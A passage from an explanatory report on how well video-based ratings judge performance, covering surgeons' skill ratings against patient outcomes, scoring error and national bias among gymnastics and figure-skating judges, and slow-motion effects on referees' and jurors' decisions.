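| Readmission | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Death | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

Patients of the lowest-rated surgeons had complications nearly three times as often as patients of the highest-rated surgeons. The size of the gap is surprising because each surgeon was rated on a single operation, while the outcomes came from their whole caseload over several years. If some of the recorded operations were unusually good or bad for the surgeon, that would normally weaken the relation between ratings and outcomes.

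The result applies to the average of ten or more ratings, so a single colleague's rating of the video would predict patient outcomes less accurately.

### Later outcomes and a different operation

Scally, Varban and colleagues (2016), in *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, used data on 3,631 patients of 20 surgeons to test whether bypass ratings also predicted patients' outcomes a year later. Patients of the top-rated quarter of surgeons had lost 67.2% of their excess weight, and patients of the bottom quarter 68.5%. High blood pressure and sleep apnea went away about equally often in both groups. Diabetes went away more often among patients of the lowest-rated surgeons (78.8% against 72.8%). With this many comparisons, one difference in the unexpected direction could be due to chance.

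The ratings therefore predicted early harm but not whether the operation achieved its purpose. Scally and colleagues suggest that other factors account for the long-term results, and note that they did not assess which techniques the surgeons used.

In *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, a letter to the journal that published the original study, Dlouhy, Rao and colleagues (2014) warned that the finding might not hold for other operations, since surgeons do a bypass in a fairly standard way. The Michigan group later found that it did not hold even for sleeve gastrectomy, a closely related operation in which the surgeon staples the stomach into a narrow tube and removes the rest.

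Varban, Greenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, compared surgeons' ratings on videos of gastric bypass with the same surgeons' results in sleeve gastrectomy. Complication rates did not differ detectably between the top-rated quarter of surgeons (5.7%), the middle half (6.4%) and the bottom quarter (5.5%). Ratings were also unrelated to reoperations, readmissions and emergency visits. The highest-rated surgeons finished sleeves faster, in 76 minutes against 88 for the lowest-rated, so something the raters saw in the bypass videos carried over to the other operation.

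This could mean that skill at one operation is different from skill at the other, or that complications after a sleeve depend less on skill of any kind. Telling these apart requires ratings of surgeons performing sleeves. Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, collected unedited sleeve videos from 25 surgeons and had peers rate the surgeons' skill. Higher ratings went with higher overall complication rates, but the correlation (0.213) was not statistically significant. With 25 surgeons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.56, so higher-rated skill might still slightly reduce complications, but a large reduction is unlikely.

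The second explanation therefore fits better, at least for complications overall. But the same study found differences in particular complications, and a later study found more by having raters answer a different question.

### Rating the technique instead of the surgeon

In *Peer Assessment of Operative Videos with Sleeve Gastrectomy* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2020), at least ten surgeons reviewed each of 30 videos of the operation and judged nine maneuvers, such as where the surgeon placed the stapler and how wide the sleeve was. Each operating surgeon's score was the percentage of maneuvers done in the best way. Scores ranged from 49.1% to 82.9%, and surgeons in the top quarter had a lower rate of surgical complications (1.54% against 2.75%).

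The outcomes that both sleeve studies reported do not support the simple conclusion that ratings of specific maneuvers predict patient outcomes and ratings of general skill do not.

| Outcome after sleeve gastrectomy | General skill: top quarter | General skill: bottom quarter | Nine maneuvers: top quarter | Nine maneuvers: bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemorrhage | 0.85% | 1.27% | 0.61% | 1.48% |
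| Reoperation | 0.24% | 0.92% | 0.37% | 0.91% |

Both kinds of rating distinguished surgeons whose patients had more bleeding and reoperations from those whose patients had less bleeding and fewer reoperations. Part of the apparent difference between the studies comes from which complications they counted. The technique study's rates of 1.54% and 2.75% cover only surgical complications, while the correlation of 0.213 was for all complications, which can include problems such as pneumonia that have little to do with stapling technique.

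Surgeons' general skill ratings may also have correlated with their choice of equipment. In the 2019 study, 83.3% of the top-rated surgeons reinforced the staple line with extra material, while none of the bottom-rated surgeons did. This reinforcement, rather than dexterity, could explain some of the difference in bleeding.

Higher ratings for a surgical step do not always mean fewer complications. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* (Grüter, Van Lieshout and colleagues, 2023) reviews another sleeve gastrectomy study, by Chhabra's group, in which peers rated five steps separately. Higher ratings were associated with less bleeding for four steps but more staple-line leaks for three. For one step, the leak rate was 0.16% in the top-rated quarter and 0.05% in the bottom-rated quarter. Even the higher rate would amount to only about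 11 leaks among all 6,915 patients, so the association between higher ratings and more leaks may be due to chance.

In the Michigan results, bypass ratings predicted early complications after a bypass fairly well, but they had no detectable relationship with weight loss a year later or with complications after a sleeve gastrectomy. A rating validated on one task therefore needs to be checked again before anyone relies on it for another.

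### What surgeons think of their own videos

Many surgeons have only their own opinion of their work. In *Evaluating the Impact of Surgeon Self-Awareness*, Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2020) had 25 surgeons rate videos of their own sleeve gastrectomies, then divided each surgeon's self-rating by the peer rating. The six surgeons with the highest ratios, averaging 1.58, had a mean peer rating of 2.98. The six with the lowest, averaging 0.94, had a mean peer rating of 3.79. Multiplying these averages suggests that the first group rated themselves about 4.7 out of 5 and the second about 3.6, so the surgeons with lower peer ratings rated themselves higher.

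Both groups had similar complication rates after sleeves. After bypasses, the surgeons who overrated themselves had more leaks (0.65% versus 0.27%). Varban and colleagues suggest that video review could be used to find surgeons with poor self-awareness who would benefit from coaching. But a low peer score also raises the ratio, so the extra leaks may reflect lower skill. In that case, ratings of the easier operation would have predicted a risk in the harder one, in contrast to the earlier failure to predict outcomes across operations.

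### Colon and kidney operations

Outside weight-loss surgery, the evidence includes a 2020 study by Stulberg's group in Illinois. Grüter and colleagues gave it one of the highest validity scores in their review. Seventeen surgeons each submitted a video of a keyhole operation to remove the right side of the colon, and at least ten peers and two experts rated each video. After colon surgery, 15.5% of patients of the top-rated quarter of surgeons had complications, compared with 20.6% of patients of the bottom quarter. The reoperation rates were 4.7% and 7.2%.

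The correlation between rating and complication rate was −0.54, so ratings accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in complication rates between surgeons. If a single rater's reliability were 0.5, replacing the panel with one rater would weaken the correlation to about −0.40.

Stulberg's group also found that colon ratings predicted complications across all the operations these surgeons performed, which seems to contradict the Michigan result on sleeves. But this finding may not be independent of the Illinois result for colon operations alone. The lowest-rated surgeons had done only 26 of the 1,120 colon operations, far too few for a precise complication rate, and the researchers used statistical modeling to stabilize the estimates. The correlation between ratings and complications was −0.54 both for colon operations and for all operations, and the correlations for other outcomes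 matched almost as closely. The colon results may therefore depend heavily on data from the surgeons' other operations, in which case the ratings' apparent ability to predict outcomes across operations would be partly a product of the method.

*Association Between Surgical Technical Skill and Long-term Survival for Colon Cancer*, a 2019 research letter covering 609 patients and 15 surgeons, reports a much larger effect. Patients of skilled surgeons had a 70% lower risk of dying over five years, according to *Surgeon skill increases colon cancer survival rates, study says* in Becker's ASC Review. The researchers thought skilled surgeons were more likely to remove lymph nodes containing cancer. With only 15 surgeons, differences between their hospitals or in later cancer treatment could explain part of the gap.

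Wang, Wilder and colleagues (2024), in *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, studied the removal of kidney tumors with robotic instruments. They cut 28 videos from 11 surgeons into 127 clips, each showing one of six steps, and at least three surgeons rated each clip. Ten of the surgeons had enough registry data for the comparison with outcomes. A score one point higher went with these changes in patients' results:

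| Outcome after partial kidney removal | Change per extra point, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Hospital stay over 3 days | −6.8 |
| Blood loss over 500 mL | −2.6 |
| Cancer at the cut edge | −8.2 |
| Emergency visit within 30 days | −3.9 |
| Readmission within 30 days | −5.7 |
| Kidney without blood supply for over 30 minutes | +9.4 |

The last result is bad for patients. Wang and colleagues suggest that better surgeons receive more difficult cases, which take longer. They adjusted for tumor size and a score of how hard the tumor was to reach, but 181 of the 569 patients had no score. If harder cases explain the longer times, they could also have hidden some of the benefit in the other rows.

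These figures look too precise for a study of ten surgeons. For cancer at the cut edge, the 95% confidence interval runs from −9.2 to −7.2. The analysis may have treated each patient as independent evidence about skill, even though all of a surgeon's patients share the same skill score.

### Few surgeons, chosen videos and busy practices

The same problem applies to the Michigan study. Its 10,343 patients make each surgeon's complication rate more certain, but the study still has only 20 skill ratings. Its main comparison is between five surgeons and five others, so any other difference between the two groups could have produced the result.

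The higher-rated surgeons operated more often. In Varban and colleagues' 2016 comparison, the top-rated surgeons averaged 240 weight-loss operations a year, the middle group 147 and the bottom group 105. A surgeon who operates often may look smoother on video and also work with a more practiced team that catches problems early. The rating would then predict complications even if the movements on the video had no effect on them. The kidney study has the same problem. One extra rating point was associated with 11 more operations a year, in a group whose median was nine, and the risk adjustment did not include volume.

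Differences in how many operations surgeons performed can't easily explain all of the difference in complications between top-rated and bottom-rated surgeons in Michigan. The gap in volume was just as large for sleeve gastrectomy, yet the two groups had similar complication rates on that operation. Experience may matter more in gastric bypass, the harder operation, but so may skill, and these comparisons can't separate the two. A hospital can still use the ratings to identify surgeons whose patients are at risk, but it shouldn't assume that teaching a surgeon to move like a top-rated one will bring the same results.

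The comparison of death rates is also weak because few patients died. The rates of 0.26% in the lowest-rated group and 0.05% in the highest correspond to about four deaths and two, assuming the surgeons' shares of bypass patients matched their shares of all weight-loss operations. The difference in all complications is much more trustworthy because it rests on far more events.

The surgeons also volunteered and chose their own videos. Surgeons worried about their technique may have stayed out, and those who took part may have sent their best work. Both would narrow the range of skill in the videos and make a relation between ratings and outcomes harder to find. But if surgeons did send their best work, the ratings would describe what they can do when things go well, and a hospital that picked videos at random could rank them differently.

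### What the reviews add

Grüter and colleagues found 55 studies of video-based assessment in keyhole surgery, only 12 of which compared scores with patient outcomes. Eleven of the 12 found a positive association, but this count overstates the evidence for the ratings because a study needed only one significant outcome to be included in it. The 11 include the sleeve study, which found no significant relation between ratings and overall complications. That study tested about a dozen outcomes. If these were unrelated to each other and to skill, at least one would be significant by chance 46% of the time. The study's result for reoperations is too strong to explain this way, but chance may explain weaker findings in the other studies.

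In some of the positive results, outcomes also did not worsen steadily as ratings fell. In a study of rectal cancer surgery that the review includes, 23.3% of patients had complications after the best-rated quarter of operations, 55.3% after the middle half and 50% after the worst quarter. The ratings distinguished the best operations from the rest, but not poor ones from average ones.

*The association between video-based assessment of intraoperative technical performance and patient outcomes* (2022), another review, covers 11 studies. Better performance was associated with fewer complications in six of seven studies and fewer reoperations in three of four, but with fewer readmissions in only one of four. The reviewers judged five of the eight studies of short-term outcomes to be at high risk of bias.

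*Association between Surgical Technical Skills and Clinical Outcomes* (Woods, Liberman and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from seven studies with 151 surgeons. Patients of surgeons in the highest-rated quarter had less than half the odds of reoperation of patients of surgeons in the lowest (odds ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.83). Differences in deaths, leaks and readmissions were not significant. The odds ratio for a combined measure of any poor outcome was 0.37, but that figure excludes one of the seven studies, the Michigan sleeve study, which had found no overall relation. The pooled analysis also does not include the two Michigan studies from 2016, whose main results were null.

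The pooled estimate for hemorrhage is much less certain than it appears. Woods and colleagues give an odds ratio of 0.66 with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.68, from two studies. An interval that narrow would normally require well over ten thousand hemorrhages, but all seven studies together covered only 17,932 operations. The pooling method bases the interval on how much the studies differ, so two studies that happen to agree can make it far too narrow.

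### Matching each video to its own patient

Most of these studies give each surgeon one score and apply it to all of that surgeon's patients. Rating the video of each patient's own operation keeps surgeons from choosing which video is rated, and it tests more directly whether what raters see affects that patient.

Addison, Bitner and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome prediction in bariatric surgery through video-based assessment*, compared video ratings with patient outcomes for 162 robotic sleeve operations by seven surgeons. At least 30 lay raters from C-SATS, a commercial service, scored each video. The scores had no relation to serious complications, but only nine patients had one, and the complications included a urinary infection and a case of pneumonia. The scores also barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.72 around a mean of 20.2 out of 25.

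Addison and colleagues conclude that higher scores predicted greater weight loss, but the evidence is thin. They found no correlation until they adjusted for age, starting weight and other factors, and they had weight data for only 88 patients at six months and 55 at a year. They report a P value below 0.001 for the total score and all five of its parts at both times. Some of the coefficients are so small that these P values may describe the whole statistical model, including starting weight, rather than the scores' contribution.

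In a small study by Goldenberg's group, one of the seven that Woods and colleagues reviewed, a single rater scored 46 prostate removals by the same surgeon. The scores were associated with whether patients had regained bladder control three months later. Because one surgeon did every operation, differences between surgeons in volume, hospital or choice of cases cannot explain the association. Differences between patients still could, because awkward anatomy can make an operation look clumsier and also make recovery less likely.

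*Surgical Performance Metrics for 1-Year Patient-Reported Outcomes After Radical Prostatectomy* (Heard, Ghaffar and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these prostate studies, analyzed videos of operations on 157 patients by 28 surgeons. Four trained raters, who did not know the outcomes, recorded what the surgeons did with their instruments and how skillfully they did it. The raters marked 80,957 gestures during the step in which the surgeon separates the prostate from the nerves needed for erections. A year after surgery, 53 patients had recovered erections.

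Recovery was more common when peeling and pushing tissue made up more of the surgeon's work, and less common when the surgeon applied more heat or electrical energy near the nerves. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of peeling and pushing multiplied the odds of recovery by 1.72, or by 1.66 after adjustment for other factors. Higher ratings for tissue handling were also associated with recovery, with an odds ratio of 3.43, but the confidence interval was wide, from 1.23 to 10.90. A link between the gestures and recovery is physically plausible, since pulling or heating a nerve can damage it. Raters can look for harmful movements when they know which ones cause the harm, but for many tasks nobody has yet identified them.

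## Errors and bias in the scores of judged sports

The gallbladder study was large for surgery, with 283 recordings and two raters for each, but judged sports produce far more data. *Judging the Judges* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018) covers about 713,000 marks that international judges gave to 81,000 performances in eight sports, including diving, ski jumping and figure skating. Three to nine trained judges scored each performance, and their marks wholly or largely decided the result.

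Most of this judging is live, and the records contain no independent measure of what a performance deserved. The International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) reviews some routines on video afterward, but *Judging the Judges* (Mercier and Heiniger, 2018), a companion paper on gymnastics, reports that these reviews are uneven. Two to seven officials take part, and some groups discuss the score until they agree while others take an average. The reviewers may know the original marks or be friends with the judges.

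Researchers estimate the right score from the panel's own marks, so the error they report for a judge is how far that judge's marks differ from those of the other judges.

### A model of judging error in gymnastics

A gymnastics judge who marks execution starts from 10 and deducts points for faults such as bent legs and falls. Mercier and Heiniger built the statistical core of the program that the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) uses to monitor these judges. They used about 118,000 marks for 18,500 performances at 21 competitions from 2013 to 2016, including the Rio Olympics.

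The model first takes the median of all the marks available for each routine as its reference score. One careless or biased judge barely moves a median. A judge's error is the judge's mark minus the reference score.

The next step is to work out how large an error is normal. Mercier and Heiniger grouped routines by their reference score and calculated the standard deviation of the errors in each group. The errors were smaller for better routines, and a simple curve fitted the pattern closely:

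σ(c) = α + β × exp(γ × c)

Here c is the reference score, σ is the normal spread of errors at that score, and α, β and γ are constants estimated from the data. In men's artistic gymnastics, σ falls from 0.31 points for a routine worth 7.0 to 0.09 for one worth 9.5.

A judge's marking score for a routine is their error divided by σ. *Judging the judges*, an Olympics.com interview with Mercier, shows why the division matters with two cases in which a judge gives 0.4 points too much.

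| | Pommel horse | Vault |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| Judge's mark | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| Error | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Normal spread (σ) | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Marking score | 1.5 | 2.9 |

Mercier considers the first error completely normal and the second outrageous. Both σ values come from the curve for men's artistic gymnastics as a whole, and the second is interpolated between published values. The FIG's program has a separate curve for each apparatus. Judges disagree more about pommel horse than about vault, so using the separate curves would probably move the two marking scores further apart. The FIG told the researchers that pommel horse judges were very unlikely to be less competent than other judges, and Mercier adds in the interview that judges move from one apparatus to another.

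A judge's overall marking score is the square root of the average squared marking score. A judge who always agrees with the reference gets 0, and one whose errors always equal σ gets 1. Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight. A judge who is exactly right on three routines and off by 2σ on the fourth also gets 1, although their average error is only σ/2.

The program also flags a mark for review if its error is more than 2σ multiplied by the judge's own overall score, which happens for about 5% of marks. At a reference score of 7.5, a precise judge with an overall score of 0.5 is flagged for an error above 0.27, while an erratic judge with an overall score of 1.5 is flagged only for an error above 0.81. This makes it harder for a normally precise judge to favor someone unnoticed, but a flagged judge may be the only one who saw a fault.

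The FIG had hand-picked "reference judges" and given their marks extra power because it assumed that ordinary judges were sometimes incompetent or biased. One of Mercier and Heiniger's main findings was that the reference judges' marking scores were no better than those of ordinary judges in any discipline, and sometimes worse. They recommended removing the extra power. That is sensible for a group of only two judges, but the comparison doesn't rule out that reference judges notice more than the others. If they noticed faults that most of the panel missed, their marks would lie further from the median and the model would count them as less accurate.

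In artistic gymnastics, female judges' marking scores were about 15% better than male judges'. Male judges almost always judge men's routines, which have ten elements instead of eight, and they train less for each apparatus. In trampoline, where male and female judges have the same training and sit on the same panels, a smaller gap remained.

### Agreement on good, bad and middling performances

Heiniger and Mercier compared eight sports and found that judges agree most closely about the best performances in every sport except dressage. They disagree most about mediocre ones. An outstanding routine contains few faults, so judges have few chances to miss one or disagree about how serious it is.

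In diving, trampoline and snowboarding, judges also agree about the worst performances, such as a run that ends in a fall. In aerial skiing, judges give separate marks for height, form and landing, and only the landing marks cover the whole range from terrible to perfect. Judges disagree most about landings in the middle of that range and less about those at either end.

Some of the judges' agreement about the best performances could come from the scale's upper limit. If the median mark is close to the maximum, at least half the judges must have given nearly the same mark. This can't explain the gymnastics result, because none of the gymnastics marks came close to 10.

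In dressage, judges agreed most about average performances and disagreed more as the quality rose. Heiniger and Mercier think this is because the judges have different ideas of what a good performance is. They found the same pattern at every level of competition in their data and from every judging position around the arena, so a bad view from one seat doesn't explain it.

Judges can agree closely in points without being able to tell performances apart. Mercier and Heiniger note that accurate vault judging doesn't make gymnasts easier to rank, because many do the same vault about equally well. *Judging in Rhythmic Gymnastics at Different Levels of Performance* (Leandro, Ávila-Carvalho and colleagues, 2017) gives figures for both agreement and reliability. At the 2013 world championships, four judges scored the difficulty of 288 routines by checking which of the planned elements the gymnast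 had performed. The ranges below cover the four kinds of equipment.

| Third of the ranking | Reliability of one judge (ICC) | Standard deviation of scores | Average error of the least accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.67 to 0.76 | 0.49 to 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.29 |
| Middle | 0.26 to 0.47 | 0.45 to 0.63 | 0.38 to 0.42 |
| Bottom | 0.80 to 0.91 | 1.31 to 1.39 | 0.32 to 0.56 |

The 0.67 for clubs in the top third replaces the 0.88 printed by Leandro and colleagues. They also report 0.89 for the average of four judges, which implies 0.67 for a single judge.

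Scores in the middle third varied about as much as those in the top third, but the judges' errors were larger, so reliability was much lower. In the bottom third, errors were about as large as in the middle, but scores varied more than twice as much, so reliability was highest there. A single ICC for the whole competition would have hidden the low reliability in the middle third. These judges were checking what the gymnast did, which is less a matter of taste than how well she did it.

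### Artistry

Bučar Pajek, Kovač and colleagues examined artistry, a more subjective part of the score, in *The Judging of Artistry Components in Female Gymnastics*. At the 2011 world championships in Tokyo, five judges recorded artistry deductions for 194 gymnasts on the balance beam. The rules allowed deductions of up to 0.8 points but did not clearly define artistry.

The judges' average deductions ranged from 0.18 to 0.39 points. The judges differed most over "sureness of performance", for which they could deduct 0.1 or 0.3. One judge deducted the full 0.3 from 158 gymnasts, and another deducted it from nine. Three judges never deducted points for inappropriate gestures or facial expressions, while a fourth did so nine times. Some judges added up their deductions incorrectly.

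All the gymnasts faced the same five judges, so a judge who was strict with everyone did limited harm to the ranking. Disagreement about the order matters more. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between two judges was 0.60 for artistry and 0.73 for the other execution deductions. Ignoring ties, this means that two judges put 80% of pairs of gymnasts in the same order for artistry, and about 86% for the other deductions. The judges agreed somewhat less about who was more artistic, and much less about how many points to deduct for a lack of artistry.

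Bučar Pajek and colleagues expected the clearer rules introduced in 2013 to help, and cautioned that their data came from one competition. Mercier and Heiniger later found that artistry judges in acrobatic and aerobic gymnastics disagreed with one another about as much as execution judges did, so judges do not always agree less on artistry.

### National bias

Comparing a judge's scores with those of judges from other countries can reveal whether the judge favors athletes from one country. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, measured this bias by subtracting each judge's usual strictness from the judge's scoring errors, then comparing the remaining errors for compatriots and for other gymnasts. They expressed the bias as a multiple of σ, the normal spread of errors for a routine of that quality.

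| Discipline | Bias toward all compatriots | Bias toward compatriots among the top eight finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Men's artistic | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Women's artistic | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Rhythmic | 0.34 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Aerobic | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Acrobatic | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Trampoline | −0.05 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |

For a male finalist with a reference score of 9.0, a bias of 0.68σ equals about 0.1 points. That is the smallest deduction a judge can make, but gaps between finalists are often small.

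Across all gymnasts, judges showed no significant bias toward compatriots in acrobatics or trampoline. In trampoline, with 343 marks for compatriots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.05, which rules out a bias as large as the one in men's artistic gymnastics. Judges also showed no significant bias against their compatriots' closest rivals in any discipline.

Individual judges vary widely around these averages. A few favored compatriots by two or three times σ. In men's artistic gymnastics, the average bias was 0.71 for South Korean judges and −0.12 for Dutch judges, but one Korean and two Dutch judges with extreme values account for part of the difference.

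The effect on results is harder to estimate. In finals on a single apparatus, the FIG nearly always avoids judges who share a finalist's nationality. It can't do so in all-around finals, where gymnasts compete on every apparatus. When Heiniger and Mercier removed the compatriots' marks, the ranking changed in 42% of the all-around finals, and the medals changed in one of them. But removing any mark can change the order when scores are close, and they don't report how often removing an unbiased judge's mark would do the same.

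Figure skating shows a bias of similar size. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, cites his earlier finding that skating judges ranked compatriots 0.45 standard deviations higher than other judges did. When a skater had a compatriot on the panel, the other judges also gave that skater higher marks than they otherwise would. He suggests judges were trading votes. If so, comparing judges within a panel understates the skater's advantage, because the other judges' marks are inflated too.

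The way judges are selected seems to affect how biased the scoring is. National skating federations tended to select judges who had shown the most bias in the past, while the central body that selected ski jumping judges preferred those who had shown the least.

After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union (ISU) stopped revealing which judge had given which mark, hoping to protect judges from pressure. Zitzewitz could still compare skaters' total scores with and without a compatriot on the panel. The advantage of having a compatriot judge rose by about 20%, though the increase was not statistically significant. It rose slightly again after the ISU introduced a scoring system that gave less weight to subjective marks. Anonymity therefore did not visibly reduce bias, and it made individual judges harder to monitor. The ISU ended anonymity after the 2014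 Olympics, so the public could see who had given which marks in 2026.

### The ice dance dispute at the 2026 Winter Olympics

In February 2026 the French ice dancers Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron won Olympic gold with 225.82 points, 1.43 more than the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates (The Express Tribune, 2026). The scoring of the free dance, the second part of the event, was disputed. The French judge, Jezabel Dabouis, gave the French pair 137.45 points and the Americans nearly eight fewer. According to AP, the Americans would have won gold without her scores.

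The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that five of the nine judges preferred the Americans and four preferred the French, three of them by small margins. The Finnish judge scored the two pairs almost equally, giving the Americans 130.97 and the French 130.94.

The American judge also scored her compatriots, Chock and Bates, higher, giving them 137.67 and the French pair 133.57. Metro Weekly saw little sign of favoritism because her mark for the French pair was close to the panel's average. That is weak evidence of neutrality, since the gymnastics judges who favored compatriots did not mark down rivals either. Her 137.67 is more relevant, because no other judge gave Chock and Bates as much. Still, four other judges preferred them too, and her margin was about half of Dabouis's.

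The ISU told AP that a range of scores is normal and that it had full confidence in the marks. Dabouis's marks were far from the rest of the panel's, but the score sheets can't show whether she was biased or sincerely preferred the French pair's skating. Comparing her marks for French and other skaters over many events would give better evidence, and the gymnastics program assesses judges this way.

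The rule for combining marks also affected the outcome. Before the reforms that followed the 2002 scandal, a skater won if five of the nine judges ranked them first, however strongly the other four disagreed. Under that rule, Chock and Bates would have won the free dance. The current system drops extreme marks and averages the rest, so the size of a judge's preference counts. Dropping the extremes did not prevent one judge from changing the result.

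The ISU later created the post of Head of Officials for figure skating and appointed Emilie Billow. She discussed judges' education and accountability with Kellar in *The New Head of Officials Promises Quality, Consistency* (2026). In October, Lenta.ru reported in *ISU рассмотрит возможность разрешить фигуристам оспаривать оценки судей* (2026) that the ISU would discuss letting skaters challenge their marks.

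### Order and reputation

National bias is easy to find because usually only one judge on the panel shares the athlete's nationality. An error shared by the whole panel also moves the median, so it doesn't change the marking scores.

The order in which athletes perform could bias all the judges in the same direction, since they all see the same sequence. The FIG puts partitions between judges' tables to stop them from influencing one another, but partitions can't prevent an error caused by the order. Mercier and Heiniger cite work by Damisch's group on the 2004 Olympics, which found that a gymnast tended to get a higher mark than expected if the previous gymnast had done well. This result depends on how well the researchers could predict the mark each gymnast deserved. If strong gymnasts tend to follow other strong gymnasts, an imperfect prediction would produce the same pattern even if the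 judges were unbiased.

Starting order raises a similar problem. If coaches save their best athletes for last, late performers will score higher even when the judging is fair. Heiniger and Mercier left starting order out of their national bias analysis and named it as a subject for later work.

The effect of reputation is at least as hard to isolate. Mercier and Heiniger cite a figure skating study by Findlay and Ste-Marie in which judges overrated skaters with good reputations. In competition records, famous skaters may get high marks because judges expect them to be good or because they are good. The whole panel knows who they are, so the records include no marks from judges who don't. Experimenters can separate the effects of expectation and skill by changing what judges know about the skaters or the order in which they watch them.

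Competition records are more useful for studying biases that vary from judge to judge. Mercier and Heiniger found no tendency among trampoline judges to favor athletes of their own sex. They also cite research that found professional basketball referees were biased against players of another race. That bias later disappeared, probably because the first study had made it widely known.

### What expert judges miss

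A few studies have compared the faults judges reported with a list of actual faults. In *Judging the judges' performance in rhythmic gymnastics*, Flessas, Mylonas and colleagues (2014) showed two videos of routines by five gymnasts to ten international judges, ten national judges and ten novices, and tracked their eye movements. According to a review by Ziv, Lidor and colleagues (2020), *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport*, the international judges reported about 40% of the faults, while the national judges and the novices each reported about 20%. The national judges also reported more faults that had not occurred than either of the other groups.

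Watching five people at once is unusually hard. International judges looked at the faults they missed for about as long as at the faults they reported, so they did not miss faults only because they were looking elsewhere. Flessas and colleagues suggest that these judges rely on something other than looking directly at a fault, and Ziv and colleagues mention peripheral vision and anticipation as possibilities.

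Two other studies in the review also found that experienced judges did better, though one was too small to be conclusive. That study, by Bard's group, compared judges' scoring of balance beam videos with that of an expert who had watched in slow motion. Four national judges made about 12 mistakes, and three local judges made about 21. In the other study, by Pizzera's group, 35 judges scored videos of vaults. Judges with higher qualifications were more accurate, but those who had performed vaults themselves were not. An earlier study by Pizzera found that judges benefited from having been gymnasts, so it remains unclear how much less accurate raters are if they have never made the movements themselves.

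The low detection rates also make the panel's median a less reliable reference. Suppose a routine has ten faults worth 0.1 points each, so it deserves 9.0. Judges who each notice 40% of the faults, independently of one another, will give it 9.6 on average, and two-thirds of their marks will be between 9.5 and 9.7. The panel will look consistent, but its median will be 0.6 points too high. Judges who notice only 20% will give 9.8 on average, and their marks will be slightly closer together. Faults that judges report by mistake would offset some of the missed deductions, but a less observant panel can still agree more closely than a more observant one.

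## Experiments that change the judgment but not the performance

To separate the effect of a performance from the effect of reputation or starting order, experimenters show the same recording to two groups of raters and change one thing about how each group sees it. Assigning raters at random should make the groups about equally strict, so any difference in their ratings larger than chance would produce must come from the viewing conditions.

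Researchers often express the size of such a difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings. The average rater in the higher group gives a higher rating than about 66% of the lower group when d is 0.4, and 84% when d is 1.

These experiments show that people's judgments depend on how they watch, but they seldom show which judgment is right, because that requires an independently known fact to check against. The performers were people or, in one case, animated figures, so the results apply to robots only by analogy, which is safer for some effects than for others.

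### Playback speed

In 2016, Caruso, Burns and Converse published experiments on surveillance footage of an attempted robbery in which the robber shot a store clerk. Participants imagined they were jurors and watched the shooting at normal speed or in slow motion. Those who watched in slow motion were more likely to think the robber had meant to kill. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64* describes a simulation based on their answers, in which 39 of 1,000 juries shown the footage at normal speed unanimously found an intent to kill, compared with 150 of 1,000 shown it in slow motion.

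The simulation makes the effect look larger than it was for any one viewer. If twelve jurors decide independently, 39 of 1,000 juries would be unanimous if each juror had about a 76% chance of voting yes, and 150 would be if that chance were about 85%. A nine-point difference in each juror's chance of voting yes can therefore produce a roughly fourfold difference in the number of unanimous juries.

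In an announcement from Chicago Booth, Caruso argues that slow motion gives viewers the false impression that the person had more time to think. Later work only partly supports this explanation. *Time and video speed perception* (Steinhof, Schroeger and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Hüttner's group told viewers how much the video had been slowed. The viewers then estimated the real duration correctly but still saw more intent.

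Caruso's participants were laypeople, and his test on sport used a single American football tackle. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) tested 88 elite soccer referees from five countries on 60 tackles from international matches. Each referee saw half the tackles in real time and half at quarter speed, and chose between no card, a yellow card and a red card. The slow clips showed the same action as the real-time ones.

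When referees watched tackles in slow motion, the odds of a more severe decision were about 2.5 times as high as in real time (a coefficient of 0.90 in the statistical model). For a typical tackle that an expert panel had judged worth a yellow card, the model gives a 6% chance of a red card in real time and 13% in slow motion. For a typical red-card tackle, the chance rises from 41% to 63%.

Slow motion thus led referees to give more red cards, both warranted and unwarranted, which helps explain why their accuracy hardly changed. They agreed with the panel on 63% of tackles in slow motion and 61% in real time. The panel's verdicts were also opinions, and its members had watched the tackles at both speeds.

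A later study, *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* (Mather and Breivik, 2020), did not find the same bias. Eighty of the 100 officials who handle matches in England's top two divisions judged 60 incidents from foreign leagues, watching each one twice. They called the contact deliberate in 53.8% of judgments after two slow-motion viewings and 56.3% after two in real time, a difference that was not significant. In slow motion, they judged yellow-card incidents more leniently and tended to judge red-card incidents more severely.

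Mather and Breivik conclude that slow motion may help officials tell moderate offences from serious ones. But the officials' decisions matched those of a panel of senior referees about equally often at both speeds (55.4% and 55.0%).

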